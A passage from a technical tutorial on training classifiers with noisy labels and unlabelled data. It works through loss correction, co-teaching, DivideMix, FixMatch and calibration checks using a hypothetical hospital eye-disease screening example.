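For the same eye, cross-entropy is 1.61 if the label is "healthy" and 0.22 if it is "diseased". The corrected loss is 1.125 × 0.22 − 0.125 × 1.61, or about 0.05, for a "diseased" label and about 1.78 for a "healthy" one. If the eye really is diseased, its label is "diseased" nine times in ten, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.78 = 0.22, exactly the loss with a correct label.

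The negative entry causes trouble in practice. If the network predicts 0.99 for an eye labelled "diseased", the corrected loss is −0.56, and it falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1. A flexible network can lower its average loss by memorising labels, as *SIGUA* (2018) describes. Forward correction usually did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

Both methods depend on a good estimate of T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by first training a network on the noisy labels. They then look for a near-perfect example of each class, meaning an image to which the network gives that label with very high probability, and read off the probabilities of all the labels for that image. The table gives test accuracy for forward correction under heavy class-dependent noise:

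| | No correction | True T | Estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 58.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was almost the same as with clean labels (68.5%), but correcting with the estimated matrix gave lower accuracy than not correcting at all. In *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), forward correction with an estimated matrix reached only 0.24% accuracy on MNIST when 45% of each digit's labels had moved to one other digit. Random guessing would have reached 10%. The estimate most likely paired the digits with the wrong labels.

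Expert checks give a better estimate, but rare classes require many checks. A random sample of 200 photographs contains about ten diseased eyes. If doctors miss 10% of diseased eyes, there is a 35% chance that all ten are labelled correctly, which would make the estimated miss rate zero.

A wrong matrix can also leave the original problem in place. In the earlier case, doctors miss 30% of diseased eyes and wrongly flag 2% of healthy ones. If the hospital assumes both error rates are 10%, an ideal network predicts "diseased" only when the true probability of disease is above 71%, the same threshold as with no correction.

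A single matrix cannot correct instance-dependent noise, because the error rate varies between examples. Suppose doctors misread 60% of early cases as healthy, while the average noise rate is still 10%. An early case then has a 40% chance of a "diseased" label, which the correction turns into (0.4 − 0.1)/0.8 = 37.5%, so the network classifies the diseased eye as healthy. Song and colleagues describe methods that estimate a matrix for each example, but these methods must first find examples with trustworthy labels.

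A small set of reliable labels may improve accuracy more than any correction. On the million shopping pictures of Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues reached 68.9% accuracy with plain training and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training with forward correction on the million noisy labels and then fine-tuning on the checked ones.

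### Selecting examples by their loss

Sample selection needs no matrix. Networks fit correct labels first, so early in training a small loss suggests a correct label. Han and colleagues' method, co-teaching, uses this as follows:

1. Train two networks with different random starting points.
2. For each small batch of examples, let each network pick the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Update each network using only the examples that *the other one* picked.
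4. Keep nearly everything at first, then reduce the share kept over the first ten passes to 1 minus the noise rate.

The networks swap examples because a network that chose its own training examples would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

On MNIST with half the labels wrong at random, co-teaching raised accuracy from 66.1% to 91.3%. In the experiment where forward correction collapsed, co-teaching reached 87.6%. With 20% of labels wrong at random, co-teaching reached 97.3% and forward correction 98.8%. Discarding data reduces accuracy more when most of the data is good. Han and colleagues assumed the noise rate was known, but a hospital would have to estimate it.

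DivideMix avoids both drawbacks, since it needs no noise rate and doesn't discard the suspicious images. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, summarise how it works. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the training examples, one for low losses and one for high. The probability that an example with loss ℓ has a correct label is then

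w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / [π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ)]

where N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the low and high curves at ℓ, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of examples under each. Suppose 90% of losses lie around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 10% lie around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An example with a loss of 0.8 then has a 69% chance of being correctly labelled. Examples that are probably wrong lose their labels but stay in training as unlabelled images, and a semi-supervised method learns from them along with the rest.

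Another option is to correct the labels. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train one network on all the data and a second on a growing set of labels that look reliable. They use the second network to estimate T, train with T, and blend the predictions into the labels only once the loss has settled. Blending them in earlier could add errors, because early predictions can be wrong about what they call "hard-but-clean" and "easy-but-noisy" examples. The method removed about a quarter of the label errors on average.

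### The case for ignoring the noise

Perhaps all this machinery is unnecessary. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, argue that a simple classifier trained as if every label were correct is close to the best one can do. Their argument rests on a measure of how much of the original signal survives the noise. With two classes it is

signal = (η_noisy − ½) / (η − ½)

or zero if that is negative. As before, η is the true probability of disease and η_noisy the probability that the label reads "diseased". For the hospitals' random noise the signal is 0.8 for every image. Where the noise makes the wrong label the more likely one, it is zero.

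Zhu and colleagues prove that a classifier trained while ignoring the noise has an expected error, beyond the unavoidable minimum, of at most roughly

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n)

Here ε is the share of images whose signal is no higher than κ, V measures how flexible the classifier is, and n is the number of labels. By this formula, a signal of 0.8 makes the second term 1.25 times as large as it would be with clean labels, so 2,000 noisy labels are worth about as much as 1,280 clean ones. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method using only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case.

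Knowing T is itself a further assumption, and it can help a lot. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, using the true T raised accuracy from 54% to 88%, even though most labels in five of the classes were wrong. The bound also depends on V, which is so large for a big network that the bound is not useful. Zhu and colleagues accept that plain training of a whole network does badly. They propose taking a network already trained without these labels, leaving it unchanged, and using the noisy labels only to train a linear classifier on its features.

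The results on human errors are impressive. They come from the CIFAR-N labels described earlier, and ProMix is the strongest earlier method in the comparison:

| | One worker's labels | "Worst" labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.8% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear, features learned from CIFAR images | 91.7% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

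DINOv2 is a foundation model for images. The last row uses the same procedure with weaker features, and DivideMix easily outperforms it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of good features than for the value of ignoring noise. With DINOv2 features, though, noise-tolerant losses added little. The best of them gained one point on the "worst" labels and none on CIFAR-100N.

Keeping the features fixed matters. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of DINOv2 on the "worst" labels, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 67.4%, whereas fine-tuning on clean labels had raised it from 96.1% to 98.2%. A hospital that follows the usual advice to fine-tune could therefore lose most of the benefit.

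I would expect the advantage to be smaller for the hospitals than for CIFAR.

CIFAR has 50,000 training images, but the hospitals have only 2,000 labels. With 1,000 features per photograph, even a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels for 1,000 photographs, including wrong ones, so it would need strong regularisation. General-purpose features may also miss the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are a sign of early disease.

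### When the errors depend on the image

Zhu and colleagues also tested synthetic instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10. The linear classifier stayed at 98.2% with 30% of labels wrong, then dropped to 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%.

Islam and colleagues ran a broader comparison of methods that train the whole network. In one set of labels, the errors come from imperfect classifiers looking at normal images. In the others, classifiers label images degraded by frost, snow, random speckle or low contrast, and the networks then train on the *original* images with those labels. These are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

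| Source of errors | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Moderate speckle | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
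| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |

The DivideMix column may reflect a training set-up that didn't suit the method. DivideMix trails plain training even at 11% noise, yet it reached 95% on human labels with more errors than that. The co-teaching results are easier to interpret. Selection helps by one to five points at low and medium noise. At about 50% noise, it either helps slightly or does serious damage, depending on where the errors come from.

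The damage occurs when many errors share a pattern. Speckled images tended to get the label "frog" whatever they showed, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. A network can learn such a pattern as easily as a true one, so the wrong labels have small losses and co-teaching keeps them. The same could happen in a clinic if doctors often mistook dust on one camera's lens for disease. The network would learn to treat dust as a sign of disease, and photos of healthy eyes taken through the dusty lens would look like its most reliable examples.

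At the hospitals' noise rate, co-teaching would probably be safe but help little. Islam and colleagues also found that mild degradation produced labels closer to human disagreement than severe degradation did, so the upper rows of the table are more relevant.

### What happens to confidence

A model can predict the right class and still give misleading probabilities. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that a network trained on noisy labels with cross-entropy learns the probabilities of the noisy labels. For the hospitals, the network would learn 0.8η + 0.1 instead of η, so it would give even an eye that is certainly healthy a 10% probability of disease.

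This matters in screening, where the threshold is usually well below one half. Suppose the hospitals want to refer every patient with at least a 10% chance of disease. An ideal network trained on the noisy labels would give every patient a probability of at least 10%, so the hospitals would refer everyone. The correct threshold on the network's output is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 18%. Forward correction with the right matrix solves the problem during training.

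Memorisation distorts confidence in the other direction, because a network that has memorised its labels assigns nearly 100% probability to the wrong ones too. Training with absolute error also pushes predictions to extremes, even without memorisation. If an eye's label has probability q of being "diseased" and the network predicts g, the expected loss is 2q(1 − g) + 2(1 − q)g. This is linear in g, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. An eye with a 40% chance of a "diseased" label therefore gets a prediction of 0, the same as an obviously healthy one. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the hospitals can no longer choose a cautious threshold.

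### What happens to rare classes

Selection by loss is especially risky for the diseased eyes. In a batch of 128 photographs, about 18 are labelled "diseased", only six of them correctly. Early in training the network has mostly seen "healthy" labels and predicts "healthy" for nearly everything, so all 18 have high losses. At a 10% noise rate, Co-teaching eventually discards the 13 examples with the highest loss in each batch. If the network still can't distinguish the six correct "diseased" labels from the wrong ones by then, Co-teaching discards about four of the six.

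One remedy is a separate threshold for each class. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each class's threshold during training, partly to keep the selection balanced. With the hospitals' error rates, the right shares to keep would be about 32% of the "diseased" labels and 99% of the "healthy" ones. But this only controls how many diseased eyes stay in training. The network still determines which ones stay, and it will tend to keep typical cases rather than unusual ones.

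This is another reason to re-read the 280 photographs labelled "diseased" before training. The hospitals can then keep every confirmed case, however high its loss, and filter only the photographs labelled "healthy".

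## Using unlabelled data when labels are scarce

Even with every label corrected, the hospitals would have only 2,000 labelled photographs and 58,000 that no doctor has read. From the unlabelled photographs alone, a network can learn which kinds are common and which resemble one another, but not which show disease. So they help only if those patterns are related to the classes, for example if similar photographs usually have the same diagnosis.

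### When unlabelled photographs help

*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* describes two standard assumptions. Under the cluster assumption, images form dense groups, and images in the same group belong to the same class. Under low-density separation, few images lie between the groups, so the boundary between classes should lie there. Most methods also assume smoothness, meaning that a small change to an image doesn't change its class. If these assumptions hold, a few labels are enough to identify the class of a whole group.

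Eye photographs may not separate into healthy and diseased groups. Their most obvious groups could reflect the camera, or whether the picture shows a left or a right eye. Disease also develops gradually, so there may be no gap between healthy eyes and early cases. Advanced cases are more likely to form their own group, but the hospitals need the least help with those.

### Self-training

In self-training, the hospitals would train a network on the 2,000 labelled photographs, use it to assign pseudo-labels to the other 58,000, and then train on both sets. Suppose the network is the useful model from the first section, which detects 80% of diseased eyes and clears 95% of healthy ones. It would flag 2,320 of the about 2,900 diseased eyes and miss 580. It would also flag 2,755 healthy eyes, so 46% of the "diseased" pseudo-labels would be correct.

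That is better than the doctors' labels, where 32% of the "diseased" ones are right. But the doctors' errors in this example are random. The 580 missed eyes probably have something in common, so training on them with the label "healthy" risks confirmation bias.

Self-training can still improve a model, because pseudo-labels move the boundary. If the network gives an eye a 70% probability of disease, the pseudo-label rounds this up to 100%, and training pushes the prediction further from 50%. When this happens to many images, the boundary moves from regions with many images to regions with few. If the classes divide there, accuracy rises without any new labels from doctors.

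### Consistency training

Consistency training uses the smoothness assumption directly. The simplest version, the Π-Model, alters the same photograph at random in two ways and penalises the network for giving different answers:

unlabelled loss = ‖p(u′) − p(u″)‖²

Here u′ and u″ are the two altered versions, and p is the network's list of class probabilities. A network that gives every photograph the same answer gets a perfect score on this loss, so training always adds the ordinary loss on labelled examples.

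Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, point out a weakness of the Π-Model: each prediction serves as the target for the other, and both can change quickly during training. Mean Teacher takes its targets from a second network, the teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the first network's:

teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × current network

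With these weights, the teacher averages over roughly the last thousand steps, so one bad update barely affects its answers.

### One step of FixMatch

FixMatch combines pseudo-labels with consistency training. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images in each training step:

1. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled images.
2. Alter each unlabelled image weakly, by shifting it slightly and perhaps flipping it, and compute the network's prediction q.
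3. If the highest probability in q is at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise ignore the image in this step.
4. Alter the same original image strongly, for instance by distorting its colours and blanking out a patch, and compute a second prediction p.
5. Penalise the network if p does not match the pseudo-label.

The loss is

total loss = labelled loss + (1/448) Σ [max q ≥ 0.95] × H(pseudo-label, p)

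The square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and H is cross-entropy. If the network gives a weakly altered photograph a 0.97 probability of disease and the strongly altered version 0.70, the photograph adds −log 0.70 = 0.36 to the sum. If the first probability were 0.90, below the threshold, the photograph would add nothing. The sum is always divided by 448, however many photographs contribute, so the unlabelled loss has little influence early in training, when few predictions reach the threshold.

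Sohn and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using the same network. The table gives test accuracy:

| | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 50.2% | 83.9% |
| Π-Model | 45.7% | 86.0% |
| Mean Teacher | 67.7% | 90.8% |
| FixMatch | 94.9% | 95.7% |

The difference between weak and strong alteration is essential. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alteration in both places, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. Setting the threshold much lower reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, even though it let in more images.

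When very few images are labelled, accuracy also depends heavily on which ones they are. With one label per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. Median accuracy was 78% when the ten labelled images were typical of their classes, but accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, when they were all outliers.

The hospitals could not use the 0.95 threshold unchanged. With one label in ten flipped at random, a network that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would never give either class a probability above 0.9, so it would accept no pseudo-labels. A real network might still pass 0.95, but only by being overconfident, perhaps after memorising its labels. Correcting the labels or using forward correction removes this limit.

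The threshold also strongly favours the healthy class. Since 95% of eyes are healthy, a network that has learned only this figure would accept every photograph as "healthy". To be accepted as "diseased", a photograph would need to show a pattern 361 times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones.

### Thresholds that adapt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for classes that the network finds hard. They count the unlabelled images n(c) that the network confidently assigns to each class c, and set

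threshold for c = 0.95 × n(c) / (largest count of any class)

The actual method adds a warm-up period and a curve that lowers the middle thresholds further. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 53.6% to 60.1%. But with 1,000 labels on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.3%. According to the paper, this is probably because SVHN's classes differ in size. A rare class never gets many confident predictions, so its threshold stays low and the method accepts wrong pseudo-labels.

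This would be a serious problem for the hospitals. Even a perfect network would label only 2,900 eyes diseased and 55,100 healthy, so the formula would set the "diseased" threshold at 0.05. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so FlexMatch would accept every "diseased" pseudo-label.

*FreeMatch (2022)* also replaces the fixed threshold of 0.95 with a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled images. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning (2026)* explains that low thresholds early in training let in more images, and higher ones later keep out errors. FreeMatch then scales the threshold for each class by the average probability that the network gives that class. For the hospitals, this again lowers the "diseased" threshold to about 0.05.

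Recent results suggest that adaptive thresholds help less on medical images. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started all three methods from pretrained networks in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*. With 100 labels on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 53% for FixMatch, 43% for FlexMatch and 38% for FreeMatch. On TissueMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, the error rates were 55%, 58% and 57% respectively, and these differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

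Any threshold also discards the most informative images, which are those near the boundary. Jiang and colleagues train a small extra network to propose corrected soft labels for the discarded images. They test which corrections help by making a trial update with them and measuring the loss on labelled and high-confidence images. Returning the most promising images to training reduced the error in all 30 combinations of method and dataset, by 1.5 percentage points on average.

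### When self-training corrects its own errors

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that a network can become more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learns from, under an assumption they call expansion. Two images count as neighbours if small changes, such as shifts or distortions, can make them nearly identical. Expansion means that any small group of images from one class, together with its neighbours in that class, is at least c times as large as the group alone.

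Suppose a group of diseased eyes has the wrong pseudo-label. By expansion, its correctly labelled neighbours outnumber it by at least c − 1 to one. Consistency training forces the network to give neighbours the same label, so it can't fit both the wrong pseudo-labels and the correct ones. It contradicts fewer pseudo-labels by fitting the correct ones, so it learns to label the whole group correctly.

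The resulting bound is

final error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

where μ is the share of images that a permitted change could carry into another class. The theorem requires c to be above 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels to be wrong *in every class*. In the formula, c also can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate of the worst class.

The useful model misses 20% of diseased eyes, so c is at most 5. Its pseudo-labels are wrong for 5.75% of photographs, and if μ is zero, the bound is half that, 2.9%. If μ is 1%, the bound rises to 5.4% and the guaranteed improvement almost disappears. A μ of 1% is plausible, since blanking out a patch could hide the tiny bulges that distinguish an early case from a healthy eye.

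Rare diseases weaken the guarantee further. A model that misses 40% of diseased eyes fails the one-third condition, even if it is right on 97% of all photographs. A model with an average error of 2.9% could still misclassify more than half of the diseased eyes.

The hospitals also cannot check expansion on their own photographs, because it concerns all possible images of each class. *Self-Training (2022)*, a survey, describes a related result for linear models, in which self-training finds the true boundary with fewer labels. That result also requires a suitable starting model and enough unlabelled data.

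### Is the unlabelled data worth using?

Much of the evidence for semi-supervised learning comes from comparisons with weak alternatives. Oliver and colleagues warned of this in 2018, after giving every method, including training on the labelled data alone, 1,000 trials to find good settings. An earlier paper had reported that, on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the Π-Model cut the error from 34.85% with labelled data alone to 12.36%. In the 2018 tests, it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%. Better tuning of the training on labelled data alone had removed most of the apparent gain.

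They also trained a network on labelled ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method they tested. FixMatch later did far better than either, but pretrained models have improved too.

*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared published FixMatch results with results from CLIP, a foundation model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP was tuned with PromptSRC, a method that trains a small set of extra inputs and leaves the model unchanged. On ImageNet, PromptSRC reached 74.0% accuracy with 2% of the labels, while FixMatch reached 71.5% with 10%. CLIP also had a newer type of network, so the difference is not entirely due to pretraining.

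Semi-supervised methods still led on most tests with the 32-pixel-wide CIFAR images. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9% and PromptSRC 90.1%. Low resolution explains part of the gap. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, PromptSRC's accuracy fell from 98.6% at 96 pixels to 77.0% at 16.

The hospitals' photographs are large enough, but they look nothing like typical web images. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) chose tasks on which foundation models do poorly without fine-tuning for *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. A linear classifier on fixed DINOv2 features reached 92% on CIFAR-10 but only 41% when sorting eye photographs into five grades of diabetic eye disease.

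Their comparison covers six datasets, each with two different numbers of labels, giving 12 settings. They fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 with LoRA and AdaptFormer, two methods that train a small number of added parameters and leave the rest of the model alone. These are average accuracies over the 12 settings:

| | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
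| Labels only | 55.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 53.9% | 48.6% | 47.8% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Self-training, one model | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Self-training, ensemble | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

SoftMatch gives less confident pseudo-labels less weight instead of discarding them. It helped with CLIP, but with DINOv2 all three threshold-based methods did worse than training on the labels alone. On the eye photographs, FixMatch did worse than label-only training in six of eight comparisons.

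The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. With one label per class on satellite images of 45 types of scene, SoftMatch raised the accuracy of CLIP with LoRA from 59.5% to 78.7%. With ten labels per class on a task of judging distance in images from a car's camera, it lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 with LoRA from 71.7% to 27.9%. The cluster assumption may explain this, since types of scene look distinct while distance varies continuously. The severity of eye disease is more like distance in this respect.

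Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, also found little benefit from simple pseudo-labels. They trained a classifier of cloud photographs on top of a fixed pretrained network, then continued training with pseudo-labels whose confidence was above 0.95. A control model received the same number of extra updates using only the original labels. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct, but the two models had nearly the same accuracy. The accepted images came mostly from easy groups, so they probably added little new information. The study did not train on altered images, as FixMatch does, so it is weaker evidence against that method.

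### Tuning without a labelled validation set

Every method here has settings, and choosing them on a validation set uses up scarce labels. Oliver and colleagues calculated that nearly 20,000 validation examples would guarantee, even in the worst case, an error estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For a model with an error rate near 5%, about 1,800 would usually be enough, but that is almost all of the hospitals' 2,000 labels. Even using all 2,000, which include about 100 diseased eyes, would measure an 80% detection rate only to within about eight percentage points.

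Zhang and colleagues choose settings using unlabelled images instead. They rank the trained models on seven criteria, such as how well a model's predictions match the clusters its features form, and pick the model with the best average rank. The chosen settings were on average 2.6 points less accurate than the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. The best single criterion came within 2.8 points of the best available, so most of the benefit doesn't require all seven. Smaller differences in the table above could therefore come from the tuning.

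These criteria carry the same risk for eye photographs as the cluster assumption does. A model that groups photographs neatly by camera could score well on some of these criteria and still be bad at finding disease.

### A sensible order of work

The hospitals should begin with the label-only baseline. After re-reading the 280 photographs labelled "diseased", they can fine-tune a foundation model on the labelled photographs, changing only a small share of its parameters. They should tune this baseline as much as any method they later compare with it.

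The next thing to try is the ensemble in the last row of the table. Zhang, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned each foundation model with each method and had each of the four resulting models label every unlabelled image. Each image's soft label was the share of votes that each class received. They counted votes instead of averaging probabilities because some models were much more confident than others. They then trained a fresh copy of one foundation model on all the soft labels in a single round, with no confidence threshold.

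The ensemble beat label-only training by about five to ten points on average, while self-training with a single model changed little. On the eye photographs, the ensemble did better than label-only training in six of eight comparisons and slightly worse in two. Like co-teaching, the ensemble relies on models making partly different mistakes, but the hospitals' four models would all learn from the same 2,000 labels. The hospitals should also measure the accuracy of the four models' combined vote, because some of the gain may come from combining models rather than from the unlabelled photographs.

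The last step is to check the gain, and the control used by Bou Dagher and colleagues is a good example to follow. The hospitals would train two copies of the model from the same starting point for the same number of updates, one with pseudo-labels and one without, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. They would then compare detection rates and false alarms on expert-checked photographs that neither copy had used. In a random sample of 500 photographs, only about 25 eyes would be diseased, so one eye would change the detection rate by four percentage points. If the gain is no larger than the variation between runs, the hospitals should keep the label-only model and pay doctors to label more photographs.

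## Checking whether unlabelled data does harm

The hospitals can check whether the unlabelled photographs helped on average by comparing a model trained with pseudo-labels to one trained without them. But average performance can improve while the model gets worse at finding disease.

### Confirmation bias, round by round

Suppose the hospitals have corrected all 2,000 labels, which leaves 100 diseased eyes and 1,900 healthy ones. They train a network on these and use it to label the other 58,000 photographs. It is at least 95% confident about 30,000 of them, and labels all of these "healthy". If disease is as common in this group as in the labelled photographs, 95% of the pseudo-labels are right, but the other 1,500 mislabel every diseased eye in the group.

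In the second round, the network trains on both sets, which together contain 1,600 diseased eyes, 1,500 of them labelled "healthy". If every photograph counts equally and the network can't tell these eyes apart, it learns to give each a 6% probability of disease.

In the third round, the network assigns new pseudo-labels. Some diseased eyes had fallen below the threshold before, because the network gave them only a 90% probability of being healthy. They resemble the eyes it has just been trained to label "healthy", so now they pass the threshold and get that label too. FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels at every training step instead of in separate rounds, but the same feedback can occur.

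Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found two ways to weaken this feedback. One is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. The other is to require a minimum number of labelled images in every batch. FixMatch has a similar safeguard. It averages the labelled and unlabelled losses separately, so the 100 correct labels count as 5% of the labelled set and the 1,500 wrong ones as 2.6% of the unlabelled set. With this weighting, the probability of disease in the second round would be 66% instead of 6%. The safeguard works only if the missed eyes look like the labelled diseased ones, which may not be true of unusual early cases.

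*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias, measured by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, gets worse as labels get scarcer. Extra pseudo-labels from another source helped more when they came early in training, so the hospitals should check the first round of pseudo-labels before training on them.

### Which measurements reveal the damage

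The table compares two models on the 58,000 unlabelled photographs. The useful model from the first section detects 80% of diseased eyes and correctly classifies 95% of healthy ones. The other model has learned, through confirmation bias, to classify every eye as healthy. The counts are expected values.

| | Useful model | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.25% | 95% |
| Photographs labelled "diseased" | 5,075 | 0 |
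| Diseased eyes detected | 80% | 0% |
| Errors in a random sample of 200 | 11 or 12 | 10 |
| Missed diseased eyes in that sample | 2 | 10 |

The useless model again scores higher on average accuracy. Rising confidence is also an unreliable sign of progress, because training on pseudo-labels raises confidence whether the labels are right or wrong. The unlabelled loss has the same defect, since it measures only how closely the network's predictions match its own pseudo-labels.

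Counting the pseudo-labels in each class is an easy check that would expose this failure immediately. Judging by the labelled set, about 5% of eyes are diseased, give or take one percentage point, so the hospitals should expect roughly 2,300 to 3,500 diseased eyes in the pool. They should count predictions for the whole pool as well as for the accepted photographs, because the accepted photographs might all be of obviously healthy eyes, correctly labelled. A plausible count is only weak evidence that the labels are right, because a network that labels 2,900 eyes "diseased" could be wrong about half of them and miss just as many diseased eyes.

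An expert can find such errors by checking a random sample of the pseudo-labels, as long as the hospitals count missed disease and false alarms separately. If the expert reads 300 accepted "healthy" photographs and finds no disease, the hospitals can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such photographs show disease. Among 30,000 of them, almost 300 could still show disease.

### Checking calibration before trusting a threshold

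The same expert sample can test the network's calibration. If the average confidence of the 30,000 accepted labels is 99%, a well-calibrated network should have made about 300 errors. An error rate of 5% in the sample would suggest about 1,500, in which case the network would be overconfident and the threshold would be letting in too many wrong labels.

Calibration can also look perfect when the network is useless. If 95% of eyes are healthy and the network gives every eye a 95% probability of being healthy, its confidence matches its accuracy. The hospitals therefore need to check calibration within groups of patients too. Suppose a network gives each eye in a set a 4% probability of disease. The set is drawn equally from three hospitals, and the true share is 2% at two of them and 8% at the third. The overall figure is correct, but the network underestimates the risk at the third hospital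 by half.

Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, states the stricter requirement as

P(diseased | p, X) = p

where p is the predicted probability and X stands for known characteristics, such as the hospital or the patient's age. To test it, the hospitals can fit a regression that predicts the true label from p and X together, using labelled photographs that the network did not train on. If X still improves the prediction, calibration fails for some group. With so few labelled diseased eyes, though, the test could easily miss a real problem.

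Kurbucz's main concern is what happens when researchers use pseudo-labels in a later analysis, for instance to estimate how blood pressure differs between people with and without the disease. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no multiplies the estimated difference by

κ = E[a_hard × a_soft] / E[a_hard²]

Here a_soft is the part of the predicted probability that X doesn't explain, and a_hard is the part of the rounded label that X doesn't explain. Researchers can compute κ from the unlabelled data before they start the analysis. In simulations where the true difference was 1, rounding at a threshold of 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.25. On census data, where the classifier was more accurate, the estimate was about 92% of the true value, but using the labelled records alone worked better. The method covers a single round of pseudo-labelling on tabular data, and κ does not predict how accurately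 a trained network will classify.

### What theory can guarantee

None of these checks can guarantee in advance that unlabelled data will help. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied how much unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed when nothing is assumed about how labels relate to the data. They gave the learner complete knowledge of how the unlabelled data are distributed, which is more than any real dataset provides. They looked at simple rules based on one number, such as classifying an eye as diseased when a measurement exceeds a cut-off.

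Ben-David and colleagues proved that if the distribution is smooth, knowing the distribution of the unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor, such as 2. With a factor of 2, a task that needs 2,000 labels would still need at least 1,000, even with 58 million unlabelled photographs. They conjectured that a similar limit holds for all types of classifier. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, proved a slightly different version of this conjecture for classifiers of limited flexibility and showed that it fails for more complex ones.

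The worst case includes labels that are unrelated to the structure of the data. In *Unlabeled Data*, Singh and colleagues (2008) prove that semi-supervised learning also does significantly better than training on labelled data alone for large classes of problems. So the results don't conflict, but a hospital has to know which kind of problem it has.

A method that places the boundary in a gap between groups can go wrong even when each class forms a single group. Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which each class follows a bell curve, one wider than the other. Placing the boundary where examples are fewest produces about a quarter more errors than the best boundary. In another example, the two curves overlap so much that the best boundary runs through the point where examples are densest. Data on eye disease could look like this, since the disease develops gradually.

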